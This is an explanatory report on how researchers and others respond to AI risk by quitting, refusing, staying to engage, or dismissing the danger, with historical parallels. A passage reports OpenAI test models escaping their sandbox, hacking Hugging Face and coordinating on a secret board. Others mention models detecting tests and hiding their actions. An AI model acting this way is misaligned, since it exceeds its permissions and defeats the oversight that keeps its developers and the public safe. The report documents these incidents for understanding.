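# Withdrawal, refusal and constructive engagement as responses to technological risk

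## Five ways to respond to a dangerous technology

People respond in different ways to a technology that may be dangerous. Some stop working on it or using it. Some refuse it in public and urge others to do the same. Some keep working on it to try to make it safer. Others decide that the danger isn't real, or that anyone who talks about it is trying to sell something. Physicists faced this choice over the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and molecular biologists faced it in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 2026, people working on artificial intelligence face it most visibly.

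A researcher at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, might think there is about a one in ten chance that the work ends in catastrophe. She can resign without telling anyone why. She can resign and publish her reasons, or stay and decline certain projects. She can move to a safety team, argue with her managers and sign open letters. She can talk herself out of the worry and conclude that the colleagues who voice it are doing marketing. Or she can decide that the catastrophe will come whatever she does and carry on as before.

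Researchers who hold similar beliefs about the danger of AI have responded to it differently. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two of his colleagues publicly backed him but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more they worry.

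### What the danger is, and why 2026

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survive but never again control their own affairs. Estimates of the risk from AI depend on how the question is worded. When the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI with present methods, cited AI Impacts' surveys in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) for a median of "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone. That figure is closer to the answer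 about losing control than to the general one.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The Associated Press, in a November 2026 story published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, defines it more broadly to include human values as well as human intent. The difference matters when a user means harm, because a model that helps a criminal as he asks follows his intent but not human values. Researchers cannot yet guarantee alignment in either sense. Marks says they have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

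People inside the companies distinguish capability work, which makes AI systems more powerful, from safety work, which aims to keep them under control and harmless, but the distinction is unclear in practice. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic to research training models to operate computers, and later leading a team that ran internal research infrastructure. The training research is capability work by almost any definition, while the infrastructure could presumably support both kinds of work. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic claim more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better. If they are right, some capability work also makes models safer in everyday use, though a powerful model can do more damage when it doesn't follow those intentions.

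Several events in close succession made the choice pressing in 2026. AI capabilities were rising fast. Late in the year METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year before, in good part because AI was helping with the work, according to WPXI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got around the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack on a secret message board. The article draws on an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had requested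 and limited to the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Also in July, staff across the leading companies signed a petition for some means of deliberately slowing AI development; The National counted more than 1,100 signatures and Nolan more than 1,300. In September OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown and delayed his own company's next training run by at least six weeks.

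### The five responses

Withdrawal means stopping work on a technology or no longer using it, with or without saying why. Refusal means openly declining to take part and saying why, usually to persuade others to follow or to change conditions. Coxon's departure was a refusal in this sense, because he urged other researchers to think about taking "this moment to call for different conditions" (quoted in The National).

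Constructive engagement means taking part in a technology's development or governance to make it safer or better directed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the early lack of easy answers about AI's risks made him face the question "of whether to work in the field at all." Part of his answer was that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Someone who believes this has a reason to take part in development.

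Denial means rejecting a risk, its meaning or the need to act on it, regardless of the evidence. Scepticism, by contrast, is doubt that rests on stated reasons and would yield to evidence. People can be in denial even if they accept that a danger exists. For example, a manager who agrees that the chance of extinction is one in ten, but plans the next product cycle without taking it into account, is denying the need to act. Cynicism is the belief that people who speak of a risk, or promise to reduce it, act from self-interest.

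Three questions help distinguish the five responses: whether a person believes the danger is real, whether they think their own conduct can affect it, and whether they contribute work to the technology. This scheme is the report's own, and others could divide the responses differently.

| Response | Is the danger real? | Can my conduct affect it? | Do I contribute work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Usually yes | Left open | No |
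| Refusal | Yes | Yes, by example or pressure | No, or not to the part refused |
| Constructive engagement | Yes | Yes, by taking part | Yes |
| Denial | No, or not in any way that matters | The question hardly arises | Either |
| Cynicism | Left open | Usually doubtful | Either |

The column about contributing work is there because a contribution can count against the person who makes it. Anthropic's declared strategy is to stay among the leaders and show by example that responsible practices are possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to set an example leads its rivals both to race and to copy its good habits. He thinks those habits are still far from good enough, so they don't make up for the added racing.

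Cynicism fits the table least well because it concerns people's motives. A cynic may be sure both that the danger is real and that every company promising to reduce it is lying. Cynicism can even support constructive engagement. Zarkesh, who regards Anthropic's founders and staff as sincere, argues that the company justifies pushing ahead largely by its distrust of everyone else who might lead, which gives it a constant incentive to think badly of competitors. In Zarkesh's account, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions." Coxon makes a similar complaint in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), describing what can feel like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Both now judge the company from outside, but they used to work there, and their accounts agree.

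### Exit, voice and loyalty

The best-known theory of leaving and staying comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he considered what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can exit, with or without switching to a competitor, or use voice, which means staying and pressing for improvement. A driver who thinks a carmaker sells dangerous cars can buy from another maker, or can join other customers in pressing the management to build safer ones. Voice is often harder and more stressful than exit. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* adds that people who leave a group are no longer complicit in what it does, and that their leaving may also signal that something is wrong.

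In Hirschman's theory, loyalty is the attachment that keeps a member from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work. It also gives more weight to a threat of resignation, because managers take notice when someone they know badly wants to stay talks of leaving.

Hirschman's less obvious claim was that easy exit can harm the organisation people leave. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. Hirschman thought the lorries had made the railways worse, contrary to what an economist would expect, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most about bad service, were the first to switch. The railways could do without their money, since the state covered the losses, and no longer faced their complaints. Similarly, the researchers most troubled by an AI company's work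 may also be the readiest to resign, and each departure may leave a staff less likely to object to the next bad decision. How often this happens is an empirical question, and depends partly on the financial cost of leaving. Coxon, for example, gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, Axios reported. Such a cost may keep critics from resigning, but it may also discourage them from speaking up.

Hirschman saw a further difficulty that fits AI closely. The driver who changes carmakers no longer has to worry about the bad brakes, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in the world its models will affect, so exit does not protect them from the harm. Hirschman argued that a member in this position has a reason to stay, for fear of what the organisation would do without internal opposition. He also noticed that this reasoning can trap people, since the worse things get, the more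 necessary their presence seems to them.

Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, calls exit and voice "not mutually exclusive", and a resignation with a public letter is both. Withdrawal is exit with little or no voice. Refusal by an employee usually combines exit and voice, and constructive engagement means staying, with however much voice the person dares to use. Denial and cynicism have no obvious place in the theory, because Hirschman's unhappy customers and members believe that something has gone wrong and might be fixed.

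### Hard cases

Someone who leaves silently has withdrawn, whatever her private reasons. Her managers may put it down to tiredness or a better offer, so her exit sends only a faint signal. The terms describe what a person is doing at a given moment, so the label can change. Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August 2026, and his withdrawal became a refusal when he published a letter explaining it on 26 November. Mrinank Sharma's case is harder to classify. He writes in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he posted his resignation letter simply to say an honest goodbye "before entering a period of quiet," and did not expect so many people to share it. If refusal requires an intention to move others, the letter was a public farewell accompanying a withdrawal, though it had some of the effects of a refusal.

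A safety researcher who stays in her job and signs protest letters is both engaged and using voice. Hubinger and Marks belong in this category. Their posts were as alarming as much of what Coxon wrote, but they still contribute work, and their stated worries concern the problem they are employed to solve. A researcher who also declines particular tasks is harder to classify. She might, for instance, agree to test a model for dangerous behaviour but not to help make it more capable, which means she refuses one part of the technology and engages with another. Her position is consistent as long as capability work and safety work can be separated where she has drawn the line.

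A person who will not use or build AI but thinks talk of extinction is hype is still a refuser, because the danger she believes in need not be extinction. TVW describes sceptics who say that doomsday scenarios distract attention from the technology's more immediate effects and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over small ones. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the takeover risk overblown and says the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get their information through AI. LeCun is not a refuser, since he has spent his career building AI, but a refuser could hold the same view. She would be sceptical about one danger and convinced of another, so we can place her in the table only once we specify which danger we mean. If she also says that everyone who warns of extinction does it to raise money, whatever they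 say or give up, she has added cynicism to her refusal.

An employee who believes disaster is inevitable but keeps coming to work fits none of the five rows. He is a fatalist, meaning he believes the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Fatalism is easy to confuse with the belief that a colleague would do the same job if he left, but someone can believe that and still think a law, or an agreement among the companies, would change the outcome. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one, but he is not a fatalist either, since a risk of more than 10 percent leaves a great deal undecided. A fatalist might do good work on a safety team, but he would not be engaging constructively, because he does not expect the work to make anything safer.

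## The case for stopping work and saying why

In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made a well-known case for refusal in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired*. He compared nuclear weapons with three technologies he expected to mature in the new century: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities that are hard to hide, but Joy thought the newer technologies would require little more than knowledge, so a small group could misuse them. Their products might also copy themselves, so one accident could spread.

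He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should decide not to develop the most dangerous of these technologies and should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States as a precedent because it had unilaterally abandoned its biological weapons programme. He accepted that relinquishment would need intrusive checks on private firms, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath. He also wrote that he would have to stop writing his own software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming.

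Refusal is easier to organize against frontier AI than against the technologies Joy feared, because only a few companies have the huge numbers of chips, the money and the expertise needed to train the most capable models. People who refuse to build advanced AI today can start with the staff of those companies, whereas Joy had to ask the whole world to hold back.

### What refusers claim now

The current argument starts from a concession by people inside the companies that nobody knows how to control an AI system much smarter than any human. Hubinger acknowledged that Anthropic has no plan for this. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, made the point more generally in an interview with Ezra Klein that Mowshowitz quotes. Robinson considers alignment a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, and says more money and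 harder work won't solve it because "we don't know how."

Releasing a system only if it behaves well in tests may not get round this ignorance, because a model's good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere if it knows it is being tested. Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them and think about that fact, and that researchers see this every day.

The companies' aims make the problem more pressing. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes a race to build self-improving systems in which each generation helps make the next. He thinks this could make fast progress uncontrollable. Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind's safety team, makes a more limited point, as reported in DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). He sees recent cases of models hacking organisations and hiding their actions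 as a sign that current systems may not be safe enough to enter a cycle of rapid self-improvement, though he doesn't consider any single case a major threat.

Refusers also argue that the AI race depends on skilled workers, who can withhold their labour. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on tools for designing AI chips at Google DeepMind, made a modest version of this claim. In a post translated in Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026), he wrote that millions of people contribute to speeding up AI, so his own slowing down would have a minimal effect. He thought it would still have some effect because a few of his skills are rare.

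That is one engineer's estimate of his own importance, and there is little evidence for the labour claim in general. The claim may also weaken over time, because staff can't withhold work that a model already does, and METR attributed a good part of Anthropic's recent speed-up to help from AI. Someone who refuses to work could reply that staff should therefore use their leverage while they still have it.

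### Who left, and over what

Nine departures between 2024 and 2026 show the range of reasons for leaving. There were others, including William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and likened the company to the Titanic, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*

| Who | Company and work | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, forecasting and governance research | April 2024 |
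| Jan Leike | OpenAI, head of alignment | May 2024 |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | February 2026 |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, safety research | August 2026 |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety research | August 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) | September 2026 |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, safety and alignment research | Announced September 2026 |
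| Robert O'Callahan | Google DeepMind, chip-design tools | September 2026 |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, safety reports | Autumn 2026 |

At least three of the people who left in 2026 seem to have decided separately, although the Italian site Punto Informatico describes the departures as a procession that Coxon apparently started. Engels and Benton had already gone when Coxon resigned, but Coxon's post did prompt Benton to explain himself sooner than he had planned. O'Callahan had fixed his date around a backpacking trip, and Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* quotes him denying any link to the "viral resignations". Their agreement is therefore better evidence than it would be if they had copied one another, although they worked in the same small industry and had probably read many of the same arguments.

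Coxon, Benton, Chughtai and Engels mainly cite the risk of human extinction. In a thread quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it and said that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his complaint is largely a prediction about what a race will make a company do later.

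Benton fears that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity within a few years, and thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. According to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research. Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm in five years.

O'Callahan's main objection is that AI is already progressing too fast, and his team was trying to make it much faster and cheaper to run. Financial Express reports that he considers the risk of doom real but uncertain and finds it "very alarming", and that he saw almost no way to move to a Google project that wouldn't accelerate AI. While still working at DeepMind, he had written in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) that AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity. He had just spent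 three weeks visiting the company's offices, partly to talk to people about the threats. In Hirschman's terms, he tried voice for at least ten months before he chose exit, and he concluded that he had no significant influence from inside.

Leike and Robinson objected to weak safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that decide whether a company takes precautions when they are inconvenient. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. According to NDTV, he also thought OpenAI was investing too little in controlling future systems. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he was refusing to work for OpenAI but was still willing to work on AI.

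Robinson's case is the most practical of the nine. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and, as far as he knew, had never met a colleague with experience in aviation or nuclear safety. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. Mowshowitz, who quotes him at length, says Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, said the core of the criticism was correct. Mowshowitz also welcomes it but thinks practices borrowed from aviation and nuclear power would not be enough to deal with superintelligence.

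Kokotajlo left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. He told the press he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", according to the New York Post (2024), which reports that he put the chance of AI destroying or severely harming humanity at 70 percent. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Sharma is the hardest to place. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) quotes his letter's warning that "the world is in peril", which reads like the extinction group. He also wrote that he had found it hard to let values govern actions, and described pressure within the organisation to set aside what matters most. These concerns are closer to a loss of trust, though in an institution more than in particular leaders.

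These reasons call for different remedies. OpenAI could largely satisfy Robinson by hiring safety engineers from other industries and taking more time over launches. New leaders might have satisfied Kokotajlo. Coxon's objection is harder for any one company to meet, because even a careful company would still be racing and making a decision he thinks it has no right to make alone.

### What SURA asks for

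Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who writes about AI risk, grouped the calls to stop under one label in 2026. He called the strategy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in an essay arguing against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the definition, which has three planks. Each is addressed to people who already take the alignment problem seriously:

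- Companies are morally obliged to stop on their own, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

Alexander, an opponent of SURA, adds that it has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Few supporters would include that description in their own platform.

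The nine leavers' stated demands are mostly milder than these planks. Benton asks for disclosure, incident reporting and independent assessment. He thinks that merely keeping AI progress from accelerating "could be a win", and he wants companies to restrain themselves together, which they can't currently do without risking action under competition law. Chughtai also calls for coordination. O'Callahan signed July's petition for a way to pace AI development because, he says on his blog, *Eyes Above The Waves*, he agrees with the statement. Robinson may come closest to the company plank, although extinction isn't his main worry. He says that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. Taken literally, that means a halt until the science exists.

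All nine quit, but that doesn't commit them to the employee plank, which says everyone in their position should quit. Leike rejected it by joining another frontier company. Coxon asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions, which they could do without resigning. Benton writes sympathetically about safety researchers who feel trapped. The unconditional demand does have supporters. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an undated online appeal, asks staff to quit, and someone defending it in the discussion says any advance in AI capabilities now would be immoral and undemocratic.

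Mowshowitz argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and that when they stop they should ideally tell others to stop too. He grants that extreme forms of SURA could do harm. He and Alexander both favour a global pause, and they disagree mainly about what calls to quit would do if there is no pause. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that humanity's chances would then depend partly on companies taking alignment seriously, and that SURA damages those chances.

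### Four separate reasons to quit

A researcher may leave because she doesn't want to contribute to the harm. This reason holds even if someone replaces her immediately. Its strength depends on whether taking part is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences. O'Callahan seems to have found this reason somewhat compelling. He liked his job and his colleagues and expected his departure to change very little, but he still wrote that he "had to quit".

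An engineer who resigns may also want to deprive the company of her skill. The effect depends on her replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work. Suppose her improvements save the company ten weeks of work a year, and three months after she leaves it finds a successor whose improvements save eight. In the first year the successor is there for nine months and saves six weeks, so the company loses four. In each later year it loses two. The loss is smaller if an equally good applicant is waiting, and larger if only a few people in the world can do the job. If she joins a rival, the industry may lose nothing.

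A third reason to leave is freedom to speak. Mowshowitz notes that when Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, released interviews with lab employees about existential risk, most of the speakers were former staff. He says the companies discourage current staff from talking about it, mainly through culture and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks don't fit this view well, since both spoke bluntly while Anthropic employed them. Leaving doesn't always bring freedom to speak, either. Kokotajlo refused to sign exit terms that would have stopped him from voicing his concerns, NDTV reports. Anthropic used to include non-disparagement terms, which bar people from criticising the company, in its severance agreements by default. In a statement reproduced in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, the company says that it has been removing these terms and that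 people who signed them are free to say they did. People who leave also stop seeing new evidence, so their first-hand knowledge soon goes out of date.

The last reason is to show that the warning is sincere. Outsiders can't see what a researcher believes, and anyone can claim to be worried. Economists call an act a costly signal when it reveals hidden information because only some people would find it worth the sacrifice. Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973 with the example of education. If studying is easier for able people, employers can use a degree to identify them, even if the course taught nothing useful. For a resignation, let F be what the researcher gives up, G what an insincere person would gain from the attention, and S what leaving is worth to someone who really fears the technology. If G is smaller than F and F is smaller than S, only the person who fears the technology would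 find resigning worthwhile, so the resignation is evidence of sincerity.

Coxon left Anthropic in early September after four months, and staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Nolan reports that the company was hoping to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon gave up his shares, so he gains nothing from raising that valuation, as he pointed out to Axios. His case therefore doesn't fit the usual cynical explanation that AI researchers talk about doom to make their product sound powerful and raise the company's value.

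Stopping work is a strong but imperfect signal of sincerity. Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, so a cynic could say that he profits when Anthropic looks bad, though he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. Attention is also a reward, and his post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Axios notes that the researchers who left Google over safety had worked there for years, presumably long enough for their shares to vest, so leaving cost them less. They still gave up future pay, and Engels had turned down offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In every case, the signal is evidence only that the person is sincere, since someone can give up a fortune for a false belief.

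Silent withdrawal doesn't work as a signal, even when the person gives up just as much, because outsiders never learn the reason. Staff who give warnings but keep their jobs make their reasons public, but they haven't visibly given anything up for them. Benton offers other evidence on Hubinger's behalf, noting that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone money.

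### Should safety researchers leave too?

Only Coxon and O'Callahan did work that clearly made AI more capable. The other seven worked on safety, governance or reporting. The argument about withholding skill does not fit them well, because a company that loses its safety researchers can keep building at the same speed with less care.

Refusers reply that safety work often speeds up development. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Leike and Amodei were among the researchers who published an influential version in 2017, as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. Models that did what people wanted were easier to sell,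 and the method helped create the product that made the industry rich.

Safety work can also make development look more responsible than it is. A respected safety team reassures recruits, customers and regulators, even if its findings seldom stop anything. Punto Informatico compares Robinson's reports to the leaflet that lists side effects in a box of medicine. His last major report accompanied Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, and Mowshowitz thinks any attentive reader would have found it alarming. OpenAI released Astra anyway. The report lent the launch some respectability, but it also gave critics evidence of faults that outsiders would otherwise have known less about.

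The argument is strongest against safety work that mainly improves the product or has no power to delay a launch. It is weaker against research that could show how to control much more capable systems, particularly if it needs access to the newest models. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?* argued for staying on different grounds, saying that worried employees should still be there when many of them together might persuade their bosses to pause. The appeal's defender replied that the time for a pause had already come. When the discussion turned to a strike, one objection was that striking now would get employees fired, while striking in a year or two might achieve something.

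Benton and Engels left but continued their safety work at METR. They no longer contribute to a frontier company's models and can examine the industry from outside. But outside evaluators depend on what companies let them see, and OpenAI set the limits of METR's Hugging Face inquiry.

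## Refusing AI on political, labour and scholarly grounds

Most people who have refused a technology objected to who controlled it, to its effect on their work or their knowledge, or to having had no say in it, rather than out of worry about extinction. All of these reasons can apply even when a system works exactly as its makers intend.

### What the Luddites objected to

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on a hand-powered frame that William Lee had invented more than two centuries earlier, in 1589. The knitters' quarrel was with the hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work. Hosiers were cutting rates and hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. Some also used wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap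 stockings cut from flat fabric and sewn together, which the knitters thought were ruining the trade's reputation. The knitters often broke the frames of hosiers who did these things and left neighbouring frames alone.

The croppers of Yorkshire come closer to the popular picture of Luddites, because they did object to the machines themselves. They finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with heavy hand shears, a skill that two machines, the gig mill and the shearing frame, made unnecessary. The croppers tried the law first, but Parliament responded in 1809 by repealing the old statutes that protected them. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson records proposals from the district to introduce the machines gradually while finding other work for the displaced men, or to tax machine-dressed cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on the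 unemployed. In a letter of 1812, Luddites demanded an end to "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", which would have left many machines in use.

Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal in the Luddites' time, and wrecking an employer's frames was one of the few ways workers could put pressure on him. Historians therefore reject the idea that the Luddites blindly hated machines, though the movement could be brutal. Luddites murdered a Yorkshire mill owner, William Horsfall, in 1812. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. Some Midlands hosiers raised their rates for a time, but the croppers' trade was almost gone within a generation.

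### Informed refusal, and the option not to build

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin gave later refusers a useful term in *Informed Refusal* (2016). Medical researchers must get informed consent by telling people what a study involves and asking them to agree. Benjamin noticed that this treats information as a step towards saying yes, and she asked what would change if institutions took an informed "no" equally seriously. She examined three cases of people she calls "biodefectors", who resisted attempts to enlist them in scientific and medical projects. She concluded that individual autonomy is too narrow a basis for bioethics, which should also ask whether a project is just, since a person can consent to a project that treats her community unfairly.

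The idea applies easily to AI, where often nobody asks for consent. Developers have trained models on books without asking the authors, and an office worker may find that a chatbot has been added to her word processor.

In 2019 a group of feminist scholars extended the argument to data in the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, a list of declarations that each pair a refusal with a commitment. In the first, the signatories refuse to assume that data carries the same risks for everyone, and commit to acknowledging that past violence and exploitation have left some communities more exposed than others.

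Designers have their own version of refusal. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Eric Baumer and Six Silberman complained that research on human-computer interaction almost always ends by recommending a new system. They proposed asking whether a low-tech or non-technical approach would work as well, whether the system would cause more trouble than it fixes, and whether it solves the real problem or only a version that a computer can handle. Suppose a university wants a chatbot tutor because students can't get appointments with lecturers. Hiring more lecturers might work as well. The chatbot might give wrong answers that staff then have to correct. And the students' real problem might be that no teacher knows them, which a chatbot that answers questions at midnight wouldn't solve.

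### Why refusers call it constructive

Scholars in this tradition insist that refusal is constructive. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, mainly study the requests that chatbots decline, but they note that in critical algorithm studies, marginalised communities have understood refusal as resistance that "enables alternative social configurations".

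Audra Simpson's anthropological study *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014) describes Mohawks of Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, who refuse Canadian or American citizenship because they hold that they are already citizens of their own nation. Each time they insist on this at a border, they reject one political arrangement and help to keep alive their nation's claim to another.

Refusal can also leave a gap that nobody fills. The Yorkshire proposals for a cloth tax came to nothing, and the shearing frames arrived anyway. Refusal seems constructive when the people refusing have an alternative in mind and some means of running it. The Mohawks had a nation with its own institutions, but the croppers needed Parliament to act for them.

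### Universities, laboratories and job applications

In June 2025 Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and a group of colleagues published an open letter asking universities to stop adopting AI uncritically. The letter asked them to resist AI features in the software staff must use, to ban AI in student assignments as they ban essay mills, and to protect teachers' freedom to set such rules. Guest and her colleagues then explained their reasoning in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025). They compare AI with tobacco and the combustion engine, which societies also adopted as progress and later regretted. They say that staff and students had no say in the adoption of AI and that universities don't treat rejecting it as a legitimate position. They also fear for critical thinking and expertise, because students who use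 AI to write may never learn to do the thinking themselves.

Some scientists share these concerns. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 researchers who write code for their work. About a quarter did not regularly use generative AI for programming. Of those who had never tried it or had given it up, 210 explained why in their own words. Ethical concerns appeared in 45 answers, as did the wish to remain a self-reliant programmer. Lack of need (42), lost time (41) and inaccurate code (40) were almost as common.

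Of the ethical answers, 25 mentioned the environment and 24 raised general objections to how companies produce and use AI, such as training it on other people's work. Mistrust of AI systems appeared in 13 answers, and 5 expressed concern that bad code would spread. An answer could fall under more than one category.

The 45 make up about 5 percent of the 868 people surveyed, who were not randomly sampled and of whom 843 worked in the United States. The figure probably leaves out many scientists with ethical doubts, since those who used the tools regularly were never shown the question. These reasons may also last longer than the practical ones, because a better model can remove complaints about bugs and wasted hours but not the objection that the company stole its training data.

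People also refuse AI that others use on them. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 job seekers in the summer of 2024. Employers increasingly use AI to screen applications before a person reads them, and the interviewees said that these systems misrepresented their professional identities and made the process dehumanising. Some used their own tools to get past the screening and shared what they learned with one another. At times they also avoided particular AI systems to regain some control over the search, which Imteyaz and colleagues call "strategic refusal".

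An applicant who avoids such a system has only withdrawn, unless she tells the employer why or agrees with her peers to stay away. The same is true of the scientists, many of whom had perhaps told nobody their reasons before they were surveyed.

### Sofia Liguori leaves Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind on 20 October 2026 over its parent company's military work. She had joined in 2023 and worked on a team that looked for beneficial uses of AI, where she used it to route electricity more efficiently through power grids. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she now calls this work "building the nice face of the devil". Nothing she built had a military purpose, but she felt it helped to present a company that did military work as a force for good. Her objection resembles the complaint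 that safety teams make a company look more responsible than it is.

Her first concern was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. Liguori says the contract made Google complicit in genocide in Gaza. Google has said that it isn't directed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence, but Breese cites reporting that Israel's defence ministry used Google's tools to identify and monitor Palestinians. The newsletter HR NEWS says that a United Nations commission of inquiry has accused Israel of genocide, which Israel denies. It also says that *Time* magazine found no evidence in 2024 that Israel was using Google's cloud for targeting.

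Liguori first tried to change the company from inside. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", under a rule against aggressive language. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", despite a petition she had signed with more than 600 colleagues. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she began a personal sick-out the next day, combining sick leave and holiday so that she did no more work for the company.

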